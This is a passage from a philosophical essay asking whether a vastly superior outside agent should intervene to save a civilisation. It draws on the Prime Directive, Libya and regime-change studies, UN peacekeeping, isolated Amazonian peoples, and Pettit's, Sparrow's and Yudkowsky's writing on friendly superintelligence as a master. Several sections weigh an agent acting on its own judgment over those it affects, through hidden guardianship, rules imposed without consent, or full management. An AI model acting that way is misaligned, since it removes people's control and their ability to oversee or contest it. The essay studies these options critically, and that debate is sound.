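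Higher stakes do justify acting on weaker evidence. If ruin does 10,000 units of harm rather than 100, and a mistaken rescue still does 10, the agent should act once the chance of ruin reaches about one in a thousand. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* supports special precautions against worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count. But some precautions do more harm than others when the danger turns out to be imaginary. A family can sensibly insure its house against an unlikely fire without giving up cooking. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion could warn the president, watch the silos more closely and get ready to bring down a missile, which would do the planet very little harm if the suspicion were wrong.

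## What past interventions achieved

Characters in *Star Trek* defend the Prime Directive, its rule against meddling with less developed civilisations, by appealing to history as well as principle. In a 1988 episode, Captain Jean-Luc Picard says that whenever humans have interfered with a less developed civilisation, however good their intentions, the results have been "invariably disastrous". If that were true, an outside agent would have reason to leave a planet alone whether or not the people there had a right to refuse its help, because the help would only make things worse.

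### The case against the Prime Directive

Starfleet's Prime Directive forbids starship crews to identify themselves to a less advanced people, mention other worlds, or interfere with the planet's social, cultural or technological development. According to one Star Trek episode, Starfleet has let sixty peoples die out rather than break the rule. But a secret order lets captains set it aside to protect Starfleet's own way of life, by destroying a particle that could make interstellar travel impossible.

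Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, attacked the rule using the episode "Dear Doctor". On a planet with two intelligent species, a disease has killed over 12 million people in one year and will wipe out one of the species, the Valakians, in less than two centuries. The Valakians ask a passing starship for help. The ship's doctor finds a cure, but decides that the Valakians are at an evolutionary dead end and that the other species, the Menk, is just beginning to develop. He persuades the captain to leave without sharing the cure.

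Dvorsky objects that the phrase "natural course" makes cruel, unconscious processes sound good, and that nobody would let cystic fibrosis run its course because it is natural. He also calls the rule social Darwinist because it treats peoples who destroy themselves as if they had failed a test for admission. He thinks a civilisation's destruction is obviously worse than "awkward socialization", and that if the Federation's early attempts to help went badly, it should have looked for better methods.

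Dvorsky is right about the Valakians. They asked for medicine, so giving it to them would not be intervention in McMahan's sense, and neither Mill nor Walzer would have objected. But his advice to keep refining one's methods is less convincing, because the people who learn from a failed attempt are usually not the ones it harms. He also assumes that contact is survivable when he uses the word "awkward", but real contact has sometimes killed half of a people within a few years.

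Picard's claim is false as he states it. After defeating Germany and Japan in 1945, the Allies rewrote both countries' institutions, and the results were not disastrous. A weaker claim, that interference usually does harm, would still be a good reason for a general rule against it. To test that claim, we would have to count both the disasters that outsiders caused and the ones that happened when they stayed away. In 1994, for example, the United Nations withdrew most of its peacekeepers from Rwanda while militias were killing hundreds of thousands of Tutsi.

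### The Responsibility to Protect and Libya

Rwanda was one reason the Canadian government set up an international commission on when outsiders should step in. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, starts from the idea that a state is responsible for keeping its own people safe, and that if it can't or won't, the responsibility passes to other states.

The commission would allow force only in cases of "large scale loss of life, actual or apprehended", or large-scale ethnic cleansing. The deaths could result from a government's neglect as well as its deliberate acts, and nobody had to have intended genocide. The interveners' main purpose had to be to stop the suffering, and they had to use no more force than necessary and have a reasonable chance of success. Force also had to be a last resort. Interveners didn't have to try every peaceful method first, but they needed good reason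 to think that the untried ones would fail.

The commission thought no body was better placed than the UN Security Council to authorise intervention. If the council failed to act, states could turn to the General Assembly or a regional organisation. Governments adopted a narrower version of the commission's proposal at a UN summit in 2005. It covers only genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. It allows collective force through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people.

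The imposed war would meet both thresholds. The false alarm would probably meet the commission's, since the deaths would result from decades of carelessness with missiles, but it fits the 2005 text badly because a president who launches by mistake may have committed no crime. The commission recognised that the condition about success would normally rule out military action against a major power, because the resulting war would be worse than the original harm. The doctrine therefore gives the least protection against the states most able to destroy a civilisation. An outside agent that could disarm those states without a war would avoid this problem, but it would either have no council to ask for permission or have to ask one on which the same states held vetoes.

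In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's army advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi in Libya, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of a foreign occupation. NATO countries began to bomb his forces. Mary Kaldor, a scholar of war, wrote in Boston Review that the resolution was a breakthrough because many kinds of state supported it and because its stated aim was to protect civilians. But she thought airstrikes were the wrong means. She would have declared the rebel areas UN protected zones and sent in peacekeepers, police and aid workers.

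The bombing continued for seven months, until rebels caught and killed Gaddafi. Jackson (2026) writes in *An Unlearned Lesson* that a humanitarian intervention had "morphed into a regime change operation". Its defenders could argue that nobody in Benghazi would be safe while Gaddafi, who had threatened them, still had an army. But the UN Security Council had not authorised anyone to replace the government, and Russia and China cited Libya when they later blocked resolutions on Syria. Libya split between rival governments and fell into a second civil war in 2014.

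It is hard to know how many lives the airstrikes at Benghazi saved. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that the available evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre there. Others think his threats were evidence enough. An intervention that prevents a massacre removes the best evidence that one was coming, so it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the intervention was necessary. An outside agent would have the same trouble proving that it had saved a planet, unless it acted very late, for example by destroying missiles already in flight.

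### Removing governments and building new ones

Libya's second civil war is only one case, and supporters and opponents of intervention can each choose examples that suit them. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) tried to avoid this by examining seventy twentieth-century cases in which a foreign government forced out the leader of a state that stayed formally independent.

Monten and Downes compared countries whose rulers were toppled by foreign governments with similar countries that nobody had invaded. On average, the targets gained little democracy by comparison and were no more likely to become stable democracies. The matching was necessary because governments mostly topple foreign rulers in poor and divided countries, which seldom become democracies anyway, so a simple before-and-after count would mislead.

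*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a summary for policymakers, finds that interveners are least likely to bring democracy when they remove a ruler but leave the rest of the regime in place. The new ruler often depends on the foreign power, has few supporters at home and doesn't hold a fair election because he would lose it. The Shah of Iran after 1953 and Augusto Pinochet in Chile after 1973 are examples. Interveners do better if they organise elections and build institutions, but only where the country is already fairly rich, has few ethnic divisions or has been democratic before. Japan and West Germany were industrial countries with little ethnic or linguistic diversity. Iraq had deep sectarian divisions, and after ten years of war and more than 100,000 civilian deaths it was barely more democratic than under Saddam Hussein.

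Downes and Monten also found that democracies were no better than dictatorships at making other countries democratic. But democracies often intervene for reasons that have nothing to do with democracy, so this finding doesn't settle whether good intentions help. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, offers better evidence by pointing to several democracies that did try to build free institutions. Those attempts seem to work in the simplest comparisons. Once the targets are matched with similar countries, chance alone could produce the apparent benefit up to one time in ten, while researchers usually require no more than one in twenty.

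Peceny admires the study but doubts that it covers enough cases. It leaves out the 1995 settlement in Bosnia and American pressure on El Salvador's government in the 1980s, because no foreign power removed the leader. Including such cases might make intervention look better. But the study also leaves out many failed attempts to remove a leader, such as American support for the rebels in Angola, and including those would make intervention look worse. Peceny suspects that the two effects would roughly cancel out.

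On the whole, these results support Mill's prediction that freedom imposed by foreigners seldom lasts, but they don't clearly support his explanation. Germany and Japan kept the constitutions they got after 1945, although few of their people had fought their own rulers for them. Wealth and previous experience of elections seem to have mattered more than whether people had fought for their freedom.

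Imposed regime change can lead to civil war, a greater danger than disappointment. In an early essay, excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, Alexander Downes reported that more than 40 per cent of states had a civil war within ten years of an imposed change of regime. He later lowered this to about a third. The percentage alone proves little, since many of these states were already unstable. But in *Catastrophic Success*, which covers about 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, Downes (2023) found that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and later conflict between the intervener and the target no less likely.

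In a short review, the political scientist James Lee Ray criticised Downes's choice of control variables, the factors held constant to isolate the effect of regime change. Suppose an invasion breaks up a country's army, and its absence then leads to civil war. If a researcher compares only countries whose armies are equally weak, the results will leave out part of the harm the invasion did. Ray thinks Downes should have controlled only for factors that came before the regime change and affected both it and the outcome.

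Researchers also disagree about which interventions lead to civil war. Downes finds that replacing only the leader is especially risky, but *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (2010) finds that regime change hardly ever causes a civil war unless it comes with both a war between states and a change of institutions. It attributes these civil wars to the damage such changes do to the state's ability to govern. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things, so an outside agent could not safely choose a method based on either of them. But both give it a reason not to wreck a country's army and administration, and destroying a missile over the sea would leave the police, courts and tax offices intact.

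Governments have continued to try. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, and many people expected a democracy to follow. Pires Alves, in *Regime change in Venezuela*, thinks a dysfunctional democracy with an economy dependent on outsiders is more likely. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, partly in the hope that its people would overthrow the Islamic Republic. The attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. According to Jackson, as of July the regime had survived and made no major concessions on its nuclear programme. Cole (2026) reports in *Iran achieved regime change in America* that Iran responded with strikes across the region and choked off the Strait of Hormuz, which raised energy prices around the world.

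Jackson blames a mistake he also finds in five earlier cases, from the Suez crisis to Libya. Leaders see how much they can destroy and assume they can produce the political result they want. An agent vastly stronger than any state would be even more tempted to assume this.

### Stopping a massacre

All of this concerns attempts to give a people a better government. An outsider may only want to stop the killing, and an intervention can do that even if it fails to produce a better government.

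In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia, whose Khmer Rouge rulers had caused the deaths of well over a million of its people in less than four years. The Vietnamese army quickly drove them from power, and the mass killing ended. Pol Pot and other Khmer Rouge leaders escaped to the jungle near the Thai border and fought Vietnam's puppet government for a decade. Most Cambodians alive in 1978 had far more reason to fear the Khmer Rouge than the insurgency that followed, though a table of imposed regime changes lists Cambodia as a country that got a civil war and no democracy. Vietnam had invaded mainly because of attacks across its own border, so the rescue didn't depend on kind motives.

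The best statistical evidence on protecting civilians comes from UN peacekeeping. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) used monthly data on armed conflicts in Africa from 1991 to 2008 to compare the number and type of UN personnel with the number of civilians deliberately killed by governments or rebels. Combatants killed fewer civilians where the UN had more troops and police, and the difference was large once it had several thousand troops and several hundred police. But they killed more civilians where the UN had more unarmed observers, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities?* notes. That could be because the UN tends to send observers to places that are already getting worse, but it doesn't support the idea that people behave better merely because somebody is watching.

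The same researchers then studied battle deaths in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*. Fighting between a government and a rebel group killed about 22 people a month on average with no UN troops present and about 6 with 10,000 troops, a fall of roughly 70 per cent. An average pair of opponents fought for about 72 months, so 10,000 troops present throughout would prevent more than 1,100 deaths per pair. Extra police made no such difference, probably because they work behind the front lines, while troops can stand between the two armies.

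Selection is a problem here too. A simple comparison will understate how useful UN troops are if they are sent to the worst wars, and overstate it if they are sent when the fighting is already dying down. In 2014 Matthew Kocher re-analysed the data on civilian killings and found "little evidence" of an effect, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon published a reply the following year.

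In 2020, Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek found a cleverer way around the problem. African countries take turns on the Security Council, and a country with a seat can get more peacekeepers sent where it wants them. The timing of its turn has little to do with how a particular war is going, so the arrival of extra peacekeepers is close to random. The extra peacekeepers still reduced civilian deaths. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), Walter, Howard and Fortna reviewed the statistical research and concluded that the main question was no longer whether peacekeeping works but how, when and why. Kocher's criticism shows that findings from a single data set can be fragile, but the later work makes it likely that peacekeepers save lives while they are present. Researchers know much less about what happens after they leave.

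In *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here’s How We Tabulated This*, researchers at PRIO, a peace institute in Oslo, simulate a much more ambitious UN peacekeeping policy between 2001 and 2013. They estimate that it would have prevented about 150,000 battle deaths and cost around $17 billion a year, twice what the UN was spending. The simulation assumes that peacekeepers would have been as effective in wars that the UN had avoided.

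Peacekeepers have also failed terribly. At Srebrenica in 1995, Serb forces took Dutch peacekeepers hostage and murdered more than 8,000 Bosniaks in a town the UN had declared safe. A protector who declares people safe but can't defend them may leave them worse off, since they might otherwise have fled.

Most UN missions arrive with the agreement of the government, and often of the rebels too, so they are only partly intervention in McMahan's sense. That probably helps to explain why they do better than invasions. They also usually try to do less. Soldiers can keep two armies apart without knowing which constitution would suit the country, but founding a democracy there requires that knowledge. Outsiders have therefore been much more successful at stopping killing than at remaking societies, although Libya shows that an attempt at the first can turn into the second within weeks.

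### Contact with isolated peoples

The nearest real equivalent to the Prime Directive concerns small Indigenous societies, mostly in the Amazon, that have little or no contact with outsiders. Their neighbours are far more powerful, and for most of the twentieth century Brazil's policy was to seek these societies out.

Contact killed many isolated people, even when it was peaceful. The Panará of central Brazil numbered several hundred when a government team made friendly contact in 1973. Two years later, 79 were alive. About half of the Nahua in Peru died after loggers reached them in 1984. Isolated people have little immunity to diseases such as influenza and measles, and when everyone falls ill at once, nobody is well enough to fetch food and water. In a 2015 study, Robert Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Kim Hill collected records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Amazonian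 societies between 1875 and 2008. Death rates were highest soon after contact and fell over the following decades because medicine improved and the survivors had built up some resistance.

An earlier study of 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil had more hopeful results. All of them lost many people around the time of contact, but most were growing again within ten years. However, the study covered only surviving populations, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a people is to survive contact.

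In the late 1980s FUNAI, Brazil's department for Indigenous affairs, gave up forced contact. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* attributes the change to the devastation officials had seen. The new policy was to locate isolated groups, usually from the air or from abandoned camps, and keep other people off their land. Officials could still make contact in an emergency. In 2019, for example, they sent an expedition with medical staff to a group of Korubo because clashes with the neighbouring Matis threatened to end in a massacre.

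*Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science* by Walker and Hill, called for governments to drop the no-contact policy and make "controlled contact". Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* summarises their reasons. Tiny populations are vulnerable to inbreeding and new diseases, and governments can't be relied on to guard their land forever. Walker and Hill also thought that isolated people stay hidden mainly out of fear, and would welcome contact once they knew nobody would enslave or massacre them. They argued that contact would happen sooner or later, and that a planned visit with doctors who stayed on would kill far fewer people than a chance meeting with a logger who had a cold.

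The response was hostile. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, replied that the editorial's examples of safe contact had been catastrophic. The journalist Jo Griffin reported that eighteen experts signed an open letter from FUNAI rejecting the proposal. Indigenous people who remembered their own first contact also objected, and The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns* reports that some of them are protecting isolated neighbours from outsiders. *Isolated tribes*, a 2015 letter to *Science*, doubted that any contact would go to plan. It predicted that oil companies, loggers and governments, which all want what is on these peoples' land, would take over a programme that began with doctors.

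Much of the dispute is about what would happen without planned contact. Walker and Hill compare planned contact with accidental contact, and planned contact is probably better than that. Their critics compare it with isolation on guarded land, which is clearly safer in the short run. The case for planned contact therefore depends heavily on whether a government can keep loggers out, and the letter in *Science*, like Walker and Hill, describes protection as far too weak. But if a government can't keep a logging company out of a forest, it is hard to believe that it could run a medical programme there for decades.

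They also disagree about consent. Nobody can ask isolated people whether they want contact without making contact, but many have given some sign of what they want. According to an article published by Amazon Watch, "uncontacted" is often the wrong word for them, because some have met outsiders before. Groups that have fled deeper into the forest, or shoot arrows at visitors, differ from Mill's man at the bridge, who doesn't know about the danger. But their refusal may not be fully informed, because they may not know about vaccines or inbreeding.

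The threats have continued. In October 2025 Survival International counted at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries and warned that nearly half could disappear within a decade unless governments and companies acted. It found that loggers threatened about 65 per cent of the groups and miners about 40 per cent. These are a campaigning organisation's estimates about people few outsiders have seen, but there is little doubt that logging and mining threaten them.

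Almost all of these dangers come from outside. A government can therefore restrain its own citizens to protect an isolated people, who remain as free as before. This protection is much easier to justify than the kind our planet needs, because guarding the planet against other aliens would do nothing about the missiles already on it. But the planet has many peoples. In the imposed war, the attacked country is in much the same position as a village facing armed loggers, and the agent can protect it by restraining the attacker.

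### From these cases to a whole planet

Nobody has ever intervened to save a civilisation from extinction, and no intervener has been as far ahead of the people it meant to help as an outside agent would be. Even the closest cases share only a few features with this one, so we need to ask why past interventions failed and whether the same reasons would apply here.

Some weaknesses of past interventions would not apply to an agent that wants nothing from the planet and can stop almost anything that happens there. States have intervened for oil or prestige, sent too few soldiers and withdrawn when voters lost patience. Hultman and colleagues noted that the UN mission in South Sudan had about 7,800 troops when the Security Council had authorised 12,500.

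Interventions can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the intervener's strength. A ruler who owes his position to a foreign power has to please both that power and his own people, which would be even harder if the power were a god. Citizens may reject even a well-written constitution because strangers wrote it. The team that contacted the Panará was friendly and experienced, but it still brought the disease. An alien visitor might carry no germs but could still do unexpected harm, perhaps by making the planet's own science seem pointless.

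This should worry the agent most when a civilisation is destroying itself slowly. Stopping that by force would require something like a new government, which outsiders tried to build in Iraq. Monten and Downes would expect such an effort to go better in countries that were already rich and well governed. The planet as a whole is probably neither, and it has never had a single government that could be restored.

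The false alarm and the imposed war are more like peacekeeping, because the agent only has to prevent the killing. But even good peacekeeping would be far from enough. If a country launched 1,000 warheads and the agent stopped 70 per cent of them, 300 would still land. We have assumed that the agent can stop them all, and studies of real soldiers cannot test that assumption. The peacekeeping evidence comes from thousands of soldiers working over months or years, so it would be reckless to extrapolate from it to a power that acts in minutes and never misses.

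What would happen without the intervention is also different. Cambodians in 1978 could at least hope to outlive the Khmer Rouge. Researchers judge an imposed regime change by comparing the country with similar ones that nobody invaded, and those countries still exist. For a planet whose missiles are already in the air, the comparison is with a world where everyone dies. A one-in-three chance of civil war afterwards would be a terrible risk to take for a slightly better government, but almost everyone would accept it to survive. The agent can't use this argument if it only suspects that a war may come, because most such planets would survive without its help.

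History is also a biased guide to extinction. Survivors of past invasions can describe the damage, and historians can count the dead. If a civilisation destroyed itself while a stranger looked on, nobody there would be left to record that the stranger could have helped. Picard can defend the rule against interference by listing the worlds that interference harmed, but nobody from the sixty peoples Starfleet allowed to die is left to argue against it.

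## Ways of protecting a civilisation and what they do to its freedom

After a rescue, a civilisation still faces a power that could overrule it again. This protector may dominate the people it protects, take away their control over the direction of their lives, and lead them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. How serious these problems are depends a good deal on the form of protection.

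### The kindly master

In an interview with Persuasion, the political philosopher Philip Pettit traced one idea of freedom back to ancient Rome. The Romans thought that having a master made a person unfree, and their standard example was a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave may spend most days as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does.

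The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry explains why we might prefer this idea to the simpler one that people are free when nobody interferes with them. On the simpler view, a slave who learned to read his master's moods, and so avoided trouble, would become freer as his skill improved. A colony that its empire barely governed would become less free if it won independence and elected a government that interfered more. Both results seem wrong. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that a power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

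Some philosophers consider power arbitrary unless it is controlled by effective rules that everyone knows, and others unless it is controlled by the people under it. Kindness and predictability meet neither condition, so power can be arbitrary even when its holder is kind and predictable. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent machine that wishes us well. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes, and he expects people would pander to such a machine much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

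This argument poses a problem for anyone who wants the outside agent to leave the planet alone. The agent can already stop almost anything that happens there, and nobody on the planet controls it. So it dominates the people even if it does nothing, just as a master still dominates a slave he leaves alone. Domination therefore gives the agent a reason to limit its own power, whether or not it intervenes. In Pettit's view, the remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character.

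Pettit thinks government power can be compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively contest its decisions. For that, officials must give reasons, every group must be able to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. A protector could imitate this by publishing the evidence behind each alarm and obeying a court that the planet's peoples appoint. If the court ruled that the protector had destroyed a harmless rocket, the protector would have to pay for the rocket and change its methods.

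Sparrow doubts that this would be enough. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. The agent might answer by giving up some of its strength, for example by building interceptors that work only if the court renews a code every year and destroying its other weapons. The court would then have real power over it. But the people would have to know that the other weapons were gone, and a civilisation a thousand years behind the agent might have no way to check. Contestation is therefore a good reply to the charge of domination only if the people being protected can tell that the rules bind their protector.

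Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but doubts that this would be so bad. Luck imagines a future humanity that has grown decadent and fearful, and decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might become a rival. Luck would prefer a machine that could act against our interests, and would stop us, to one that never could and would let us go ahead. Luck thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while somebody is still able to stop us for the right reasons. Luck also finds it suspect to wish a wise and benevolent alien civilisation out of existence merely because it could interfere with us.

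Luck's example shows that preventing an atrocity can be worth some domination, though Luck agrees that people have less freedom in the better future. The example assumes that the machine interferes only when it should, which people living under it can't be sure of. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would meet that condition.

Parents are a more ordinary example. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would sacrifice the care and closeness that children need. She therefore wants the least dominating arrangement that still provides both. According to the encyclopedia entry, children's rights were an improvement because they reduced this power, even though no law could remove it entirely. If a planet needs a protector at all, the same reasoning favours one with no more power than the job requires.

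### The $250 gift

A protector could also respect every rule and still leave people with little influence over how their lives turn out. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Free to Optimize* gives an example. Suppose an AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you the remaining $250. You earned 99.975 per cent of the money, but your work did not change how much you ended up with, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would earn nothing.

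A second AI gives you $1,000,000 at the start, whatever it expects you to do, and leaves the rest to you. You earn the same $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750.

| What you would earn yourself | Your total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Your total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

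Under the first policy, your work doesn't change your total, at least until you can earn more than a million, whereas under the second, every dollar you earn adds a dollar to it. The second AI constrains you less, even though it gives four thousand times as much.

One objection is that the first AI has left, so if you stopped working now you would have only $250, and your work therefore matters. Yudkowsky replies that an AI that can predict you has already responded to your decision. If you had been going to stop working, it would have known, and you would already have a million dollars. He is comparing what happens to people who behave differently under the AI's fixed policy, rather than what happens next to someone who already has $250. For a civilisation that lives beside the same protector for centuries, the policy seems more important, because it will apply on many more occasions.

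How the AI chooses the gift matters more than the gift's size. If the second AI had chosen $1,000,000 because it wanted you to finish with exactly $1,999,750, it would have constrained you as tightly as the first. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue finds it "a bit scary" that the same gift could be better or worse depending on how the giver chose it. In a comment under the essay, a reader suggests a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard.

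A low guarantee does better on this test. An AI that promised to top you up only to $1,000 would have given you nothing, and nearly all your choices would have made a difference. Similarly, if an agent guarantees only a planet's survival, the inhabitants' laws, wealth, friendships and music still depend on what they do. If it also guaranteed steady growth and happy marriages, they would have far less to decide. This is another reason to prefer the kind of limited intervention that Sterba eventually asked of God.

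Even a low guarantee takes away people's control over whether they survive. Suppose two nuclear powers spend thirty years negotiating away their arsenals, and then learn that a stranger would have stopped the missiles anyway. They might feel a little foolish. But Yudkowsky allows that we don't always care who achieves something, and says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or the AI succeeded. Avoiding death in a nuclear war seems much more like curing cancer than like earning a living, which people may want to do for themselves.

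### Counting on a rescue

People may also stop looking after themselves once they expect help. Yudkowsky mentions children who inherit a hundred million dollars and never find much reason to exert themselves. Economists describe a related problem, moral hazard, in which someone insured against a loss has less reason to avoid it.

Kuperman (2007), in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, compares the Responsibility to Protect to an insurance policy for ethnic groups. When a state attacks such a group, other states protect it and often help it win more autonomy. Some militants may start a rebellion that they know will provoke a massacre, because they expect this help. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman argues that genocidal violence is often retaliation for a rebellion, so a doctrine meant to prevent such violence can help cause it.

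The prospect of foreign help can lead a group to start a rebellion it would otherwise avoid. Suppose its leaders value victory at 100, defeat with reprisals at −50, and not rebelling at 0. If they have a 20 per cent chance of winning alone, rebellion is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 to them, so they don't rebel. If they expect foreign aircraft to raise that chance to 50 per cent, rebellion is worth +25, so they fight, with a 50 per cent chance that their villages suffer reprisals. These numbers are invented, but rebel leaders in Kosovo seem to have made a similar calculation. One of them, Hashim Thaçi, later told the BBC they had known that their attacks would bring retaliation against civilians and endanger a great number of lives.

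Critics doubt that the pattern is general and offer other explanations for the violence. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes several of them alongside Kuperman's own chapter, among them Robert Rauchhaus on the "misapplication" of moral hazard theory and Jon Western on its "illusions". Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, thinks that scholars borrowed the concept from insurance too hastily, and wants to add the probability of genocidal violence to the analysis. That seems useful, because if a government was going to expel a minority anyway, the minority lost little by rebelling, and the hope of rescue is a poor explanation of the expulsion.

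Another difference from insurance is that a reckless driver usually suffers in the crash too, whereas the leaders of a rebellion may survive while villagers who never joined it are killed. It would be perverse to withhold protection from the villagers to discipline the leaders, and Kuperman doesn't propose it. His first reform, as summarised by the LBJ School at the University of Texas, is not to intervene in ways that help rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. He would also deliver aid in ways that don't prolong the fighting, and use outside resources to persuade governments to make concessions before a conflict turns violent.

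Rebels who counted on states to rescue them have often been disappointed. A protector that never failed would tempt people much more strongly to take risks. In the arms race between West and East, fear of a ruinous war could give each bloc a reason not to build more weapons. If a protector promised to prevent that war, each bloc would again do better to build them whether or not the other did, so the promise could revive the arms race.

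The agent could avoid this by destroying every nuclear missile that anyone launches, even in a war too small to end the civilisation. A bloc would then gain little by building missiles it could neither use nor threaten to use. This policy would create better incentives, but it guarantees more than survival, so it would leave the planet's people with slightly less control over their future.

The temptation to count on a rescue would be worse if the ruin were slow. A fishing fleet that expects somebody to restock the sea has no reason to spare the last breeding ground. It wouldn't help much for the protector to pretend that no rescue is coming. Yudkowsky points out that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran America's central bank while investors expected it to save them from their mistakes.

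### From advice to full management

In a story by Yudkowsky, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky lists ways a friend could help. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, burn A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into A. The friend could also let him make the mistake and learn from it. Fred gets the diamond in most of these cases, but they differ in how large a part he plays and whether he knows what happened. An outside agent protecting a civilisation has a similar range of choices.

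| Form of protection | What it prevents | Do people know about it? | Who authorises it? | Can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and advice | Ignorance of the danger | Yes | It needs no authority | At any time |
| Delay | An ending that people may not have settled on | Usually | The agent, unless people agreed beforehand | Yes, if the agent says in advance when |
| Blocking only the final catastrophe | Extinction | Yes, if the agent acts openly | The agent in an emergency, or a treaty | After each rescue |
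| Stable improved rules | Whatever the rules make impossible | Yes, once people have studied them | The agent, unless it asks first | The agent can leave, but the rules may be hard to undo |
| Hidden guardianship | Whatever the guardian chooses | No | Only the guardian | Only if the guardian wishes |
| Full management | Nearly every serious harm | Yes | Perhaps the founders, and nobody since | In principle, if people can still manage alone |

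Advice interferes least. Yudkowsky thinks people should usually go no further than advice with each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the decision is his, because we are bad at guessing what our friends would want if they knew better, and too fond of running their lives. But Yudkowsky doesn't think we would be helping Fred by giving him a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it. Someone who supplies a dangerous power takes on more responsibility than someone who only comments on it. Our agent supplied nothing, so its position is closer to the friend's. It must still advise carefully, because if it can predict which words will change a president's mind, it may be manipulating the president even when every word is true.

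Delay and blocking the final catastrophe both use force only at particular moments, and people govern themselves in between. They are still exposed to the agent's power, so they remain dominated even if the agent promises to use it rarely. The domination might end if others could enforce that promise.

Stable rules work differently, because people can learn them and put them to use. Yudkowsky observes that people pray to gods but not to gravity. They know that gravity won't make an exception for them, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes. He suggests that one of the least harmful gifts a superior power could give would be a world with better rules and no meddling gods. In his 2004 proposal, he wanted such rules to be few enough to learn in a reasonable time. He has in mind changes to basic facts of life, such as everyone growing old and weak, rather than a longer legal code.

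Suppose the agent could alter the planet once so that no nuclear explosion was possible there, and then leave for good. Physicists would discover this and generals would plan around it. The agent would no longer dominate anyone, and nobody would have a reason to flatter it or wait for its help. The people might resent never having been asked, and they would be worse off if they ever needed a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid. This form of protection is still attractive because it would last without anyone ruling them.

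The method's weakness is that few of the things we want to prevent are as simple as an explosion. A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* warns that the rules people want may be so complicated that applying them takes intelligence. "No genocide" can't be a law of nature like gravity, because somebody has to decide which killings count. An agent that enforced such a rule case by case would be a judge, and people would have good reason to plead with it. The method works much better for the imposed war and the false alarm, where one kind of weapon does the killing, than for slow ruin, where the damage comes from millions of ordinary activities.

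Tegmark's hidden "protector god" avoids some of these problems. People who don't know they have a protector won't take risks expecting it to save them, and they will go on believing that they direct their own lives. But Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable to want to actually steer our lives, not just believe that we do, much as we want to be loved by a person rather than a convincing puppet. People also can't contest a hidden protector's decisions, because they don't know anyone has made them. Secrecy therefore reduces moral hazard but makes domination worse. If the secret came out, people would have to wonder which other events in their history had been somebody else's decision.

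### The Culture and its Minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe full management at its most appealing. The Culture is a rich and peaceful society some eleven thousand years old, whose people live in perfect health for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. Besides protecting its own citizens, the Culture has a Contact Section that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes, "overtly or covertly", in their history.

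In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky objects less to the meddling than to the Minds taking over the role of main character. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it. He finds the same fault in Narnia, where four children help to defeat the White Witch but the lion Aslan could have done it without them. Because the Minds don't need the humans, the humans' wish to be needed goes unmet, and inventing small jobs that a Mind could do better and almost instantly wouldn't solve this. Yudkowsky would prefer people to grow gradually into something like Minds themselves, with nobody creating beings far above them in the meantime.

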